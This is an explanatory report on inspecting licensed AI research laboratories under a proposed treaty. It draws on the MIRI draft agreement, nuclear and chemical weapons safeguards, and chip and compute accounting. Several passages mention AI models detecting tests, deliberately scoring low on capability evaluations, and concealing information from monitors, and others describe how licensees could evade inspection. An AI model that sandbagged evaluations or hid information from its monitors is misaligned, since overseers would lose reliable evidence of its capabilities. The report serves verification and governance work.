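# Inspecting compliance at licensed AI research facilities

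## What inspectors of a licensed AI laboratory would have to confirm

A licensed AI research facility would be a laboratory permitted to do AI research that an international treaty forbids everywhere else. The idea comes from proposals to stop the development of general or autonomous AI, meaning systems that could do most kinds of intellectual work or act for long stretches without a person directing them. Some of these proposals make an exception so that a few scientists can continue studying dangerous systems under guard. The organisation running the laboratory, the licensee, would be responsible for complying with its licence. An international body, the inspectorate, would employ the inspectors. No such treaty or laboratory appears to exist as of early December 2026, so what is known about inspecting one comes from draft agreements, technical experiments and the experience of inspectors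 in other fields, especially nuclear and chemical weapons control.

### Why a prohibition might have an exception

A ban without exceptions would be simpler to police, because anyone who trained a very large model would be breaking it and inspectors would not need to know what the model was for. The case for an exception is that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and learning how may require building some.

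Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, sketched an early version of such a laboratory, which he called the Island, in an April 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Experts there would try to build God-like AI in an air-gapped facility, one with no connection to outside networks. Every other attempt would be illegal, and a system could leave for commercial use only once it was provably safe. Hogarth's precedent was CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN is a good precedent for taking the profit motive out of research but a poor one for the rest of the plan, since particle accelerators are legal elsewhere. Hogarth offered the Island as a thought experiment and did not discuss how outsiders would check what happened there.

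Six months later, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) proposed an institution based on a similar idea. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) MAGIC would be the only body allowed to do advanced AI research beyond a defined level of capability, and it would work at a single secure site. A global moratorium would stop everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing. To maintain the moratorium, member states would have to monitor and control the hardware. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, adds working conditions, including an isolated network, security clearances and regular vulnerability testing. It also argues for making the laboratory exclusive because, with computing capped everywhere else, the consortium's researchers would have no rival to race against.

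*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a system meant to avoid a monopoly on advanced AI, which is a danger in itself. An international organisation would concentrate most frontier computing in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Member states would independently monitor those facilities and keep the means to halt them, including collective off-switches.

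Other proposals limit the amount of computing rather than where research takes place. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency and its member states agree on a limit on computation. The agency can lower the limit if better algorithms make it too high, or raise it if there is strong enough evidence of safety, such as provable guarantees.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most useful of these texts for an inspector comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.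 An Executive Council, at first just those two states, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and coordinate inspections day to day.

The draft regulates AI mainly by the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as a multiplication. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to get answers or actions. The total FLOP in a training run depends on how many chips worked on it, how fast and for how long, so an outsider can estimate it from physical facts. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set limits by what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it.

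| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code, data and expected FLOP; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special carve-outs |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

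The thresholds are based on what people could do with unmonitored hardware. The draft would let anyone keep a cluster equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored facilities. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. The upper limit is strict by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need more study.

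A fixed limit on FLOP also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the monitoring threshold. The draft therefore restricts some research regardless of scale, including better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over scattered chips, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each activity as "banned", which no one may do, or "controlled", which may continue under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

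None of the fifteen articles covered in MIRI's *Summary* sets up a licensed laboratory, meaning a standing institution with the right to do what others may not. The closest is a clause on carve-outs, under which the technical body could authorise safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles, with runs above 10^24 FLOP if necessary. Scher and colleagues know the joint-laboratory proposals but prefer a halt because, in their view, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, including an international body. Yet they name a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later. They therefore disagree with MAGIC partly about whether the guarded laboratory should open on the first day of the prohibition or after years of a full halt.

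Under the MIRI draft, a run of 10^25 FLOP without a carve-out is a violation, and inspectors can prove the violation from its size alone. At a licensed facility, the same run might be an experiment that the licence permits. Inspectors there would need to find out what the run was, which is much harder to establish than its size.

### What exists in December 2026

On 22 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards for frontier AI and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada and Singapore but not the United States or China, without which the body would have little to inspect. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging countries to agree within a year on a framework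 for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

AI companies' commitments are voluntary. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined a call from Paris on 9 November for independent assessment and better incident reporting, but the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is no firmer. It does not oblige companies to report anything to regulators, and no US federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The two governments have apparently agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but Lee and Hedlin doubt that they collect enough information from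 their own companies to share. The closest thing to an inspector inside a laboratory is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works in an AI company with its agreement.

Legal scholars are working on firmer designs. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Like the MIRI draft, this is a proposal.

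### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is one of two international organisations that already do comparable work. It inspects nuclear sites under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. States that have given up nuclear weapons under the treaty must declare their nuclear material and accept safeguards, which are the accounting, sensors and inspections the agency uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared facilities that the agency monitors. Each state negotiates its own safeguards agreement, so inspectors can see more in some countries than in others. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access so that they can look for undeclared material, but states can decline it. A planned nuclear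 deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia leaves it out, though the agency's head still called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, 18 November 2026). The IAEA cannot punish states itself. Its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

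The nuclear system fits AI badly in one respect. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, do not have to accept these safeguards on all their nuclear activities. An AI inspectorate would do most of its work in those two countries.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces a ban that applies equally to all its members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their chemical weapons, their former weapons plants and the parts of their civil chemical industry that handle chemicals of concern, and the OPCW inspects them. Scher and colleagues note that members have declared 97 weapons production facilities and have since destroyed most of them under verification. A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit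 to any site on the other's territory. Here too, the inspectors only report. The member states decide what to do, through the OPCW's Executive Council and its conference of all members, and can take grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

Both systems start from a declaration, a formal statement of what a state has and does. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it contains is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it contains everything it should. If a state accurately declares one plant but omits another, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

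### Four questions for the inspector

The licensee of an AI facility would declare its chips, its experiments and the computing time each experiment used. Inspectors would have to confirm that all the declared equipment is there, that each declared run matched its declaration, that nobody ran anything else on the equipment, and that no related work went on elsewhere. None of these checks concerns motive. Likewise, the MIRI draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so that nobody has to prove intent.

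If a facility had declared 4,000 H100 chips and inspectors counted only 3,600, the shortfall would be serious because the missing 400 could be in use in another building. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, 400 chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Undeclared extra chips would be just as worrying, since any work done on them would be missing from the accounts.

Suppose all 4,000 chips are present and the licence permits one experiment: training a model of a given size on a named body of text, to test a method for monitoring its behaviour. The licensee could use the declared number of chips for the declared time but train a different model, one better at designing AI systems. Counting chips and hours would not reveal the change. To check whether the run matched its declaration, inspectors need evidence about its content, such as the code, the data and saved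 copies of the model from different stages of training.

Inference makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to verify that an existing AI is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence, than to verify whether someone is creating a new one. In August 2025 they could treat this problem as less pressing, because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to advance that research much. Inspectors of a licensed facility could not treat it that way, since the facility might hold the most capable models in the world, and its licence would presumably allow some uses of them and forbid others.

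The third matter is *whether anyone ran anything else*, which inspectors would check by examining gaps in the record. The 4,000 chips together could do 10^24 FLOP in about 70 hours, so a complete training run at the size where the MIRI prohibition begins could fit into a long weekend that the licensee reports as maintenance. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the chips' idle time as carefully as for their recorded work.

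Inspectors cannot confirm from inside the licensed facility whether related work took place elsewhere. Researchers who learn there how to train a model with a tenth of the computing power can take that knowledge to another employer, and someone can carry out a copy of the model's weights on a storage device. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same limit, and the IAEA pursued undeclared work in Iran and North Korea with the help of intelligence from other states.

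## Writing a licence that can be checked

The wording of a licence determines much of what inspectors can confirm. If a licence permits "research to make AI safer", inspectors could watch the laboratory for years without proving a violation, because researchers can describe almost any experiment on an AI model as safety research. A licence that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP is easier to check, because inspectors need only a way to measure how much compute each run uses.

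### Four kinds of term

A licence can cap the size of a run, list the methods researchers may use, state the purpose of the work, or limit what the resulting model can do.

Inspectors can check a cap on FLOP by counting chips and hours, but where one run ends and the next begins is open to judgement. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and a licensee trains a model with 9 × 10^23, saves it, and trains the saved copy with another 9 × 10^23 a month later. Both sessions are legal if the cap applies to each one separately, but together they break it if the cap applies to all the training behind one set of weights. The drafters also have to decide whether to count the computing that another model used to write the training data.

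If a licence lists approved methods, inspectors can compare a run's code and settings with the list. They can establish which training algorithm ran, but they have to judge whether a modified version is still the listed method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 possible verification methods, suggests checking that large runs use only methods that were already known or are irrelevant to frontier AI. Deciding what is "irrelevant" takes an expert, and experts will disagree. Training data is even harder to list. Scher suggests limiting how much of the data AI systems wrote, which systems may write it, or what subjects it covers.

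Inspectors have no instrument for measuring purpose. They can read research plans, interview staff and ask whether an experiment is larger than its stated purpose requires, but one run can serve two purposes. For example, researchers who train a model to deceive people so that they can test a lie detector on it also learn how to train a deceptive model.

A limit on what the model can do addresses the danger most directly. Inspectors can observe the model's scores on agreed tests, but not the highest scores it could reach with better prompting or a little more training. According to Scher, nobody can yet put an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The scores also come too late to prevent a breach, because the model must exist before anyone can test it.

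Drafters can combine these terms. One of Scher's examples is a rule to stop models from automating AI research. It would limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research skill. An inspector with a trustworthy record of the data could check the 5% limit by counting. The test score would be easier to dispute because a model might do badly on purpose.

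### Research on chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits research on the substances it exists to eliminate. Its Schedule 1 lists chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little other use (UK government, 2016). The rules for this research are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

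A state may make or keep the listed chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing gas masks and antidotes. The state may hold no more than one tonne in total for these purposes and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It must also be able to justify the types and quantities.

Most production has to take place at a "single small-scale facility". One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Further facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory making less than 100 g a year for those three purposes does not have to declare the work or admit inspectors under these rules.

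The single small-scale facility also has limits on its equipment. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit and need little more than a tape measure to do so. The limits also slow down cheating, since small vessels working in batches cannot produce a large stock quickly.

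A state planning a new facility must send the OPCW a detailed technical description, with diagrams and an inventory of equipment, at least 180 days before work starts. It must give the same notice of planned changes. Before the facility opens, the state and the OPCW conclude a facility agreement that sets out detailed inspection procedures for the site. Every year the state declares what the facility made and used, and for what purpose. It also submits a forecast at least 90 days before each year begins, so inspectors can compare the facility's actual activities with those planned.

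Inspectors visit the declared facilities and can install monitoring instruments. How often they visit depends on the chemicals, the site and the work. At the single small-scale facility, they verify that the declared quantities are correct and that the total stays within one tonne. At the 10 kg facilities, they must also confirm that nobody makes an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical or diverts a declared one, and that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". This last check is useful because it makes the purpose partly checkable. A state that declares 8 kg of nerve agent for testing filters has to explain why the tests need 8 kg, though whether the explanation is good enough is still a matter of judgement.

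Members have had to revise the rules. States must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before transferring a Schedule 1 chemical to another member. Since October 1999, according to the OPCW's edition of the treaty, they may give notice at the time of transfer for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a toxin with medical and diagnostic uses. Schedule 1 itself changed in June 2020, 23 years after the treaty came into force, and the OPCW (2020) told members that the existing declaration rules would apply to the new entries. States could not have legally used a newly invented nerve agent in the meantime, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. But the routine declarations depend on a list that goes out of date.

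International inspectors deal with states, so each state needs its own authority over its laboratories. The Australian Government (1994) created a permit system by law. Officials can vary a permit's conditions or revoke it, and national inspectors check compliance. An AI treaty would need a similar system if national governments, rather than the inspectorate, issued the licences.

### Centrifuge research in Iran

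In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme. The deal let Iran continue research on advanced centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear terms as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists each type of centrifuge that Iran could test, and Iran could not build or test any other type.

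The annex also used engineering to keep research separate from production. A centrifuge splits the gas into an enriched stream and a depleted one. Iran agreed to recombine the two streams from its IR-6 and IR-8 test machines through welded pipes, so that the tests left no enriched uranium to stockpile. Inspectors could check the welds instead of having to judge whether Iran meant the work as research. The nearest equivalent in an AI licence might be a duty to delete a model's weights after an experiment, but showing that no copy survived would be much harder.

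For 15 years, Iran could test centrifuges with uranium at only one pilot plant, at Natanz. It had to declare its stock of rotor tubes, the spinning parts of the machines, and let the IAEA count and number them. The agency also had monitoring equipment at the sites and could ask for daily access. Its May 2019 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, gives the numbers below.

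| Centrifuge | Testing with uranium that the annex permitted | What the IAEA reported in May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| IR-4 | One machine, plus a connected group ("cascade") of up to 10 | Up to 11 installed and tested |
| IR-5 | One machine | One installed and tested |
| IR-6 | Single machines and "intermediate cascades"; up to 30 machines from mid-2024 | Up to 33 installed, of which up to 10 tested |
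| IR-8 | Single machines and "intermediate cascades"; up to 30 machines from mid-2024 | One installed and tested |

Where the annex gave a number, inspectors could check compliance by counting. Eleven IR-4 centrifuges were exactly the one plus ten it allowed. The annex also capped the older IR-1 machines at Iran's main enrichment plant at 5,060, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, noted that every quarterly IAEA report had confirmed Iran's compliance with that cap.

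The annex caused trouble over the IR-6 because it did not say how many machines made up an intermediate cascade. The number was in a separate research plan, which Iran gave the IAEA but never officially published. David Albright, a critic of how Iran carried out the deal, quoted the plan as allowing tests of "roughly 10" IR-6 machines and later "roughly 20". Albright (2017) reported in *Update on Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* that Iran had run 13 to 15, and that most people took "roughly 10" to allow one more or one fewer. On that reading Iran had broken the limit, but the words he quoted do not define "roughly".

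The timing was vague too. The plan divided the work into "approximately equal" periods, which Albright took to mean about four years at ten machines. That would have put the move to twenty in about January 2020. In April 2019 President Hassan Rouhani ordered twenty installed, and an Iranian nuclear official said this was within the deal because the ten-machine cascade had succeeded. Carmi (2019) reported in *Iran’s Holiday Prologue to Exploiting Nuclear Loopholes* that European diplomats had begun reviewing whether it was. Carmi argued for publishing the plan, partly because this might deter Iran from testing the plan's limits.

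By May the IAEA had found up to 33 IR-6s installed. Read literally, the annex restricted *testing*, and Iran had tested only up to ten with uranium. The agency reported that "technical discussions" about the machines were continuing. *Iran’s centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog*, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, pointed out that the agency had also dropped its usual statement that the research was "within the limits defined" in the deal, and wrote only that Iran had used centrifuges "specified" there. The inspectors knew exactly how many machines were installed but could not say whether that number was a violation.

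Albright raised two further disputes of the same kind. By August 2017 Iran had built eight IR-8 machines, although on his reading it could test only one with uranium. The plan had no provision for spares, which he took to mean that Iran could not have any. Iran also allegedly used permitted "quality assurance" checks on IR-8 parts to do more mechanical testing than the deal allowed. An AI licence would lead to similar disputes if it capped experiments without a rule on spare chips, or if it exempted debugging without defining it.

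The negotiators had foreseen some of this. They required agreement, before the deal took effect, on a template for describing each centrifuge type and a procedure for measuring the performance of three of them. The Joint Commission, in which the parties settled questions about the deal, later issued nine documents of clarifications. One set out how to calculate the enrichment capacity of those three types, according to Iran's state news agency (IRNA, 2016).

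The Commission could also approve exceptions. Iran had agreed not to operate hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians handle radioactive material, larger than 6 cubic metres without approval. In January 2016 the Commission let it keep two of about 16 cubic metres each (Joint Commission, 2016). The decision gives their dimensions to the centimetre, forbids any connection between them, and restricts their use, subject to continuing IAEA checks. This is a good model for an exception in an AI licence, because an inspector can tell exactly which equipment it covers and what it allows.

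### Describing the site

In ordinary nuclear safeguards, much of this detail goes into two documents for each facility. The state supplies the first, called design information, mostly by filling in a questionnaire. It describes the facility's purpose, capacity and layout, how nuclear material will move through it, and how the operator will account for that material. Inspectors then visit to check that the building matches the description. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists this check, called design information verification, among the standard methods at declared sites.

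The state and the IAEA agree on the second document, the facility attachment. It sets out how the general safeguards agreement applies to one site: where to measure material, which records to keep, and what inspectors will do when they come. Without it, the two sides would have to argue when inspectors arrived about what a general right of inspection means in that building.

The deadline for the first document matters. Under the IAEA's older rule, a state had to supply design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the plant could be nearly finished. Under the later rule, Modified Code 3.1, the state must start supplying it when it decides to build. Iran promised in the 2015 deal to apply the later rule fully. States must also keep the information current. In January 2018, for example, Iran sent the IAEA an update for its Fordow plant to cover a temporary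 position for a single centrifuge.

For an AI laboratory, design information would cover the chips, the power supply, data storage, and every cable leading out of the building. It would need to show how the chips are connected, because that determines how many can work on the same training run. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a confidential inventory of chips, servers, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment. She considers this hard to achieve at present because no international body has the authority to demand one. A treaty that created an inspectorate would remove that obstacle. The equivalent of the facility attachment would then name the cables, power feeds and storage systems that inspectors could monitor.

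### Registering experiments in advance

Design information changes slowly, but a laboratory may start several experiments in a week. Scher proposes that organisations whose legitimate work resembles forbidden research should register their plans with the inspectors beforehand, and gives two American precedents, clinical trials and research on human subjects. Approval need not take as long as it does in those cases, because software could screen the plans.

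Registration mainly prevents accidental violations, since the inspectorate can tell researchers that a plan breaks the rules before they start. It also stops licensees from claiming that a violation was accidental. If inspectors later find forbidden work, either they misclassified it when they approved the plan or the licensee bypassed registration. Bypassing registration is a serious violation, whatever the experiment was for.

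Plans change once work begins, and the OPCW's 180 days' notice would be far too long for AI research. American rules on human-subjects research offer a better model. Researchers need a review board's approval before they change an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a participant. An AI licence could likewise let the licensee stop a run at any time but require approval to extend it, use more chips or change the data. It could allow small changes within a stated margin, such as 5% of the registered FLOP, to avoid a repeat of the argument over "roughly 10". The inspectorate would keep every version of the plan so that nobody could rewrite it to fit the result.

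Scher acknowledges the harder problem that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Suppose a team registers a study of smaller models that are easier to interpret, then finds that its technique also makes training ten times cheaper. The team followed its plan but produced the kind of knowledge the treaty was supposed to hold back.

A licence can specify what the licensee must do after an unexpected result. The Iran deal required approval at a point where research became more consequential. Iranian universities could model new centrifuges on computers, but during the first ten years Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval before it built a prototype for mechanical testing. Iran also agreed to go from single machines to larger groups "in a logical sequence". An AI licence could similarly require separate approval for each increase in scale, as well as capability tests at fixed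 points during a training run. If a score passed a stated level, the licensee would have to stop the run, lock away the weights and tell the inspectors.

Such a result should not count as a violation if the licensee reports it promptly. Otherwise the researchers who make the most important discoveries would have the strongest reason to hide them. Two other measures in Scher's catalogue would help inspectors find unreported results: review of research before publication, and independent testing of models for capability gains that the declared work does not explain. Scher treats such gains as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

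### A declaration for an example facility

A licensed facility might have 1,000 H100-class chips and a licence that requires advance registration of any training run above 10^22 FLOP and forbids any run above 10^24. Its declaration for one month might look like this, with the other details chosen for illustration.

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Site | One computer hall; floor plan, power supply, network diagram and all outside connections attached |
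| Chips | 1,000, in 125 servers of eight, with serial numbers and rack positions; no other AI chips on site |
| Working speed | 10^15 operations per second per chip, in an 8-bit number format |
| Meaning of "run" | All training that contributes to one set of weights, including restarts and further training of saved copies |
| Runs above 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Runs above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | One, called R-1; plan attached |
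| Runs up to 10^22 FLOP | No advance registration; the licensee logs the chips, times and code version of each and declares the monthly total |
| Finished models | A list of the models the licensee may run, with permitted uses |
| Changes to equipment | 30 days' notice; the licensee may replace a failed chip sooner, one for one, once inspectors confirm the failure |

The replacement rule comes from the Iran deal, under which the IAEA confirmed that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it.

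R-1 tests whether a monitoring program can detect when a model is concealing information. The licensee plans to train a model with 10 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run should need 6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The licensee assigns 500 chips to the run, which at their declared speed would finish it in 600,000 seconds, just under seven days. The plan allows a margin of 5% and sets four points at which the licensee must pause and test the model.

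An inspector can check these figures against one another before the run starts. If the licensee had asked for 500 chips for three weeks, the computing time would not match the model size and the data. The licensee could still train a different model of the same size, and only evidence from the run would reveal that.

The facility also has much more capacity than R-1 needs. Its 1,000 chips together could reach 10^22 FLOP in less than three hours and 10^24 in less than twelve days. The Schedule 1 rules slow down cheating by limiting the size of vessels. A similar limit on chips would allow only about 32 if a 10^24 run were to take a year. With 1,000 chips, enforcing the cap depends almost entirely on inspection.

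The log of small runs is there because small experiments can be important. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP. The example facility could do that much computing in 17 minutes. In a 30-day month, it could complete 259 runs of 10^22 FLOP without having to register any of them. Together, those runs would use more than twice as much computing as the largest run the licence allows.

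## Accounting for chips and computing time

R-1, the one large run in the example declaration, would use only a fraction of the computing time available on 1,000 chips in a month. Inspectors would want to know what the chips did the rest of the time. The obvious method is to add up the available computing time, subtract what the licensee can explain, and look at what remains. Nuclear inspectors have long kept such accounts for plutonium and uranium, and their experience shows how large the errors can be.

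### The material balance

The IAEA divides a nuclear site into material balance areas, each of which may be a whole plant or part of one. The boundary has to fall where the operator can measure everything that crosses it and establish how much material is inside. The operator records receipts and shipments, takes stock about once a year, and lists every batch. The state sends the list to the IAEA, whose inspectors check it against the material itself.

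The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms gives the formula that ties these records together:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Receipts include anything produced on the site, and shipments include measured waste. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, it should hold 105 kg at the end. If the operator finds 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for.

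Whether that kilogram matters depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies are separate, identifiable items, so their balance should be zero, and any other result points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Powders, liquids and gases are bulk material, which the operator has to weigh and sample, and some of it sticks to the inside of pipes. Operators of bulk plants therefore expect a nonzero balance, and in some years a plant will appear to have gained material.

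The IAEA has standard values for the error, based on operating experience up to the 1970s and stated as a standard deviation. They are 0.2% of the material for a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% for a plant making plutonium fuel, 1% for a plant separating plutonium from used fuel, and 25% for a separate waste store.

A thief can exploit this error by removing less material than the inspectors already expect to be missing, which the glossary calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The glossary also describes cruder methods, in which an operator falsifies records, replaces fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrows material from another plant during the inspection.

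### Significant quantities and deadlines

To decide how much error they can accept, inspectors need to know how much material would be dangerous. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the uranium needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon.

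The deadlines depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else it needed. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

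An earlier edition of the IAEA glossary, from 2001, turned these estimates into detection goals. Inspectors aimed to detect a sudden loss within a month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for material needing further enrichment or irradiation. Because metal could be made into weapon parts in an estimated 7 to 10 days, inspectors might have met the one-month goal and still detected a theft only after the parts were finished. The agency could set longer goals for countries where it had found no sign of undeclared work, and it has since moved to inspection plans tailored to each state.

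The 2001 edition also gives the statistical standards. When inspectors check a sample of items, they choose its size to give either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a loss, depending on the level of assurance they want. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, because they have to investigate each alarm.

### When a plant is too large for its accounts

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan shows what happens when measurement error exceeds the dangerous quantity. The plant is meant to dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. It would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the Japanese electricity companies' federation, as reported by the American campaign group SRS Watch (2023). The plant was 25 years behind schedule at the time.

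One per cent of 6.6 tonnes is 66 kg, more than eight significant quantities. Even if nobody stole anything, the yearly balance would be off by more than 66 kg about one year in three. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors set their alarm so that an honest operator would trigger it 5% of the time, it would go off only when about 109 kg or more appeared to be missing. Stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 190 kg to have a 90% chance of triggering it.

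A smaller plant with equally good instruments does not have this problem. Japan's older plant at Tokai separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, according to *Data*, a page on the country's plutonium stocks by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. One per cent of that is 2.6 kg, well below a significant quantity. But CNIC pointed out that small discrepancies can add up to more than 8 kg over several years. The Japanese government replied that inspectors also rely on seals and surveillance.

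The IAEA had to go further at Rokkasho. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* notes that no model existed for safeguards on that scale when the agency began discussing the plant with Japan in 1988. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, states that everyone involved had always recognised that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity. The agency therefore supplemented its measurements with evidence that the plant was operating as declared.

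Inspectors planned to check the material inside the process about every ten days, using inventory figures that the operator could supply almost immediately. They helped to calibrate nearly 100 tanks and witnessed three rounds of measurements for the most important ones. An on-site laboratory would analyse their samples to avoid the delay of sending them to Austria. More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems would track the material through the plant. Ehinger and Johnson still considered well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource.

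Frequent checks work best against a sudden theft. If someone removes 8 kg in one night, the loss stands out more in a ten-day account than in a yearly one. If someone takes 25 g a day for most of a year, the loss in any one account is much smaller. Adding the accounts together does not remove the error from a scale that always reads slightly high.

### Counting the chips

Chips are counted as individual items, like fuel assemblies, so their balance should be exactly zero. For the example facility, the balance area would include the computer hall, the spare-parts store and the repair bench. The inventory would start from the serial numbers and rack positions the licensee declared. If the licensee starts the month with 1,000 chips, receives eight and ships eight, it should finish with 1,000, and measurement error could not explain a count of 999.

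Repairs are the weak point, because a chip that the licensee reports as broken may still work, or another company may be able to repair it. Nuclear inspectors compare what the sender of a shipment declared with what the receiver measured. If one plant declares that a drum weighs 100 kg and the next plant measures 95 kg, someone has to explain the missing 5 kg. Inspectors of an AI facility could test a failed chip before it left and ask the manufacturer to confirm that the same serial number arrived. Alternatively, they could watch the licensee destroy it.

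Inspectors could test a random sample of chips on each visit instead of examining every one. Suppose the licensee has replaced ten of its 1,000 chips with dummies. Inspectors would have to open and test about 205 chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. If 100 were dummies, they would need to test only about 22 for the same chance. If there were just one, they would need to test 900, so sampling would save little work.

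Serial numbers make it harder for a licensee to borrow chips for the day of an inspection, but inspectors cannot rely on them alone. The licensee could copy a printed label, or alter the software that reads the number from the chip. It could also put faster chips in the old housings, so that a correct count would understate the facility's computing capacity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing chips with known reference chips, or taking some apart and scanning their layers. They would not simply trust the manufacturer's figures, since a manufacturer might be helping its own government to cheat.

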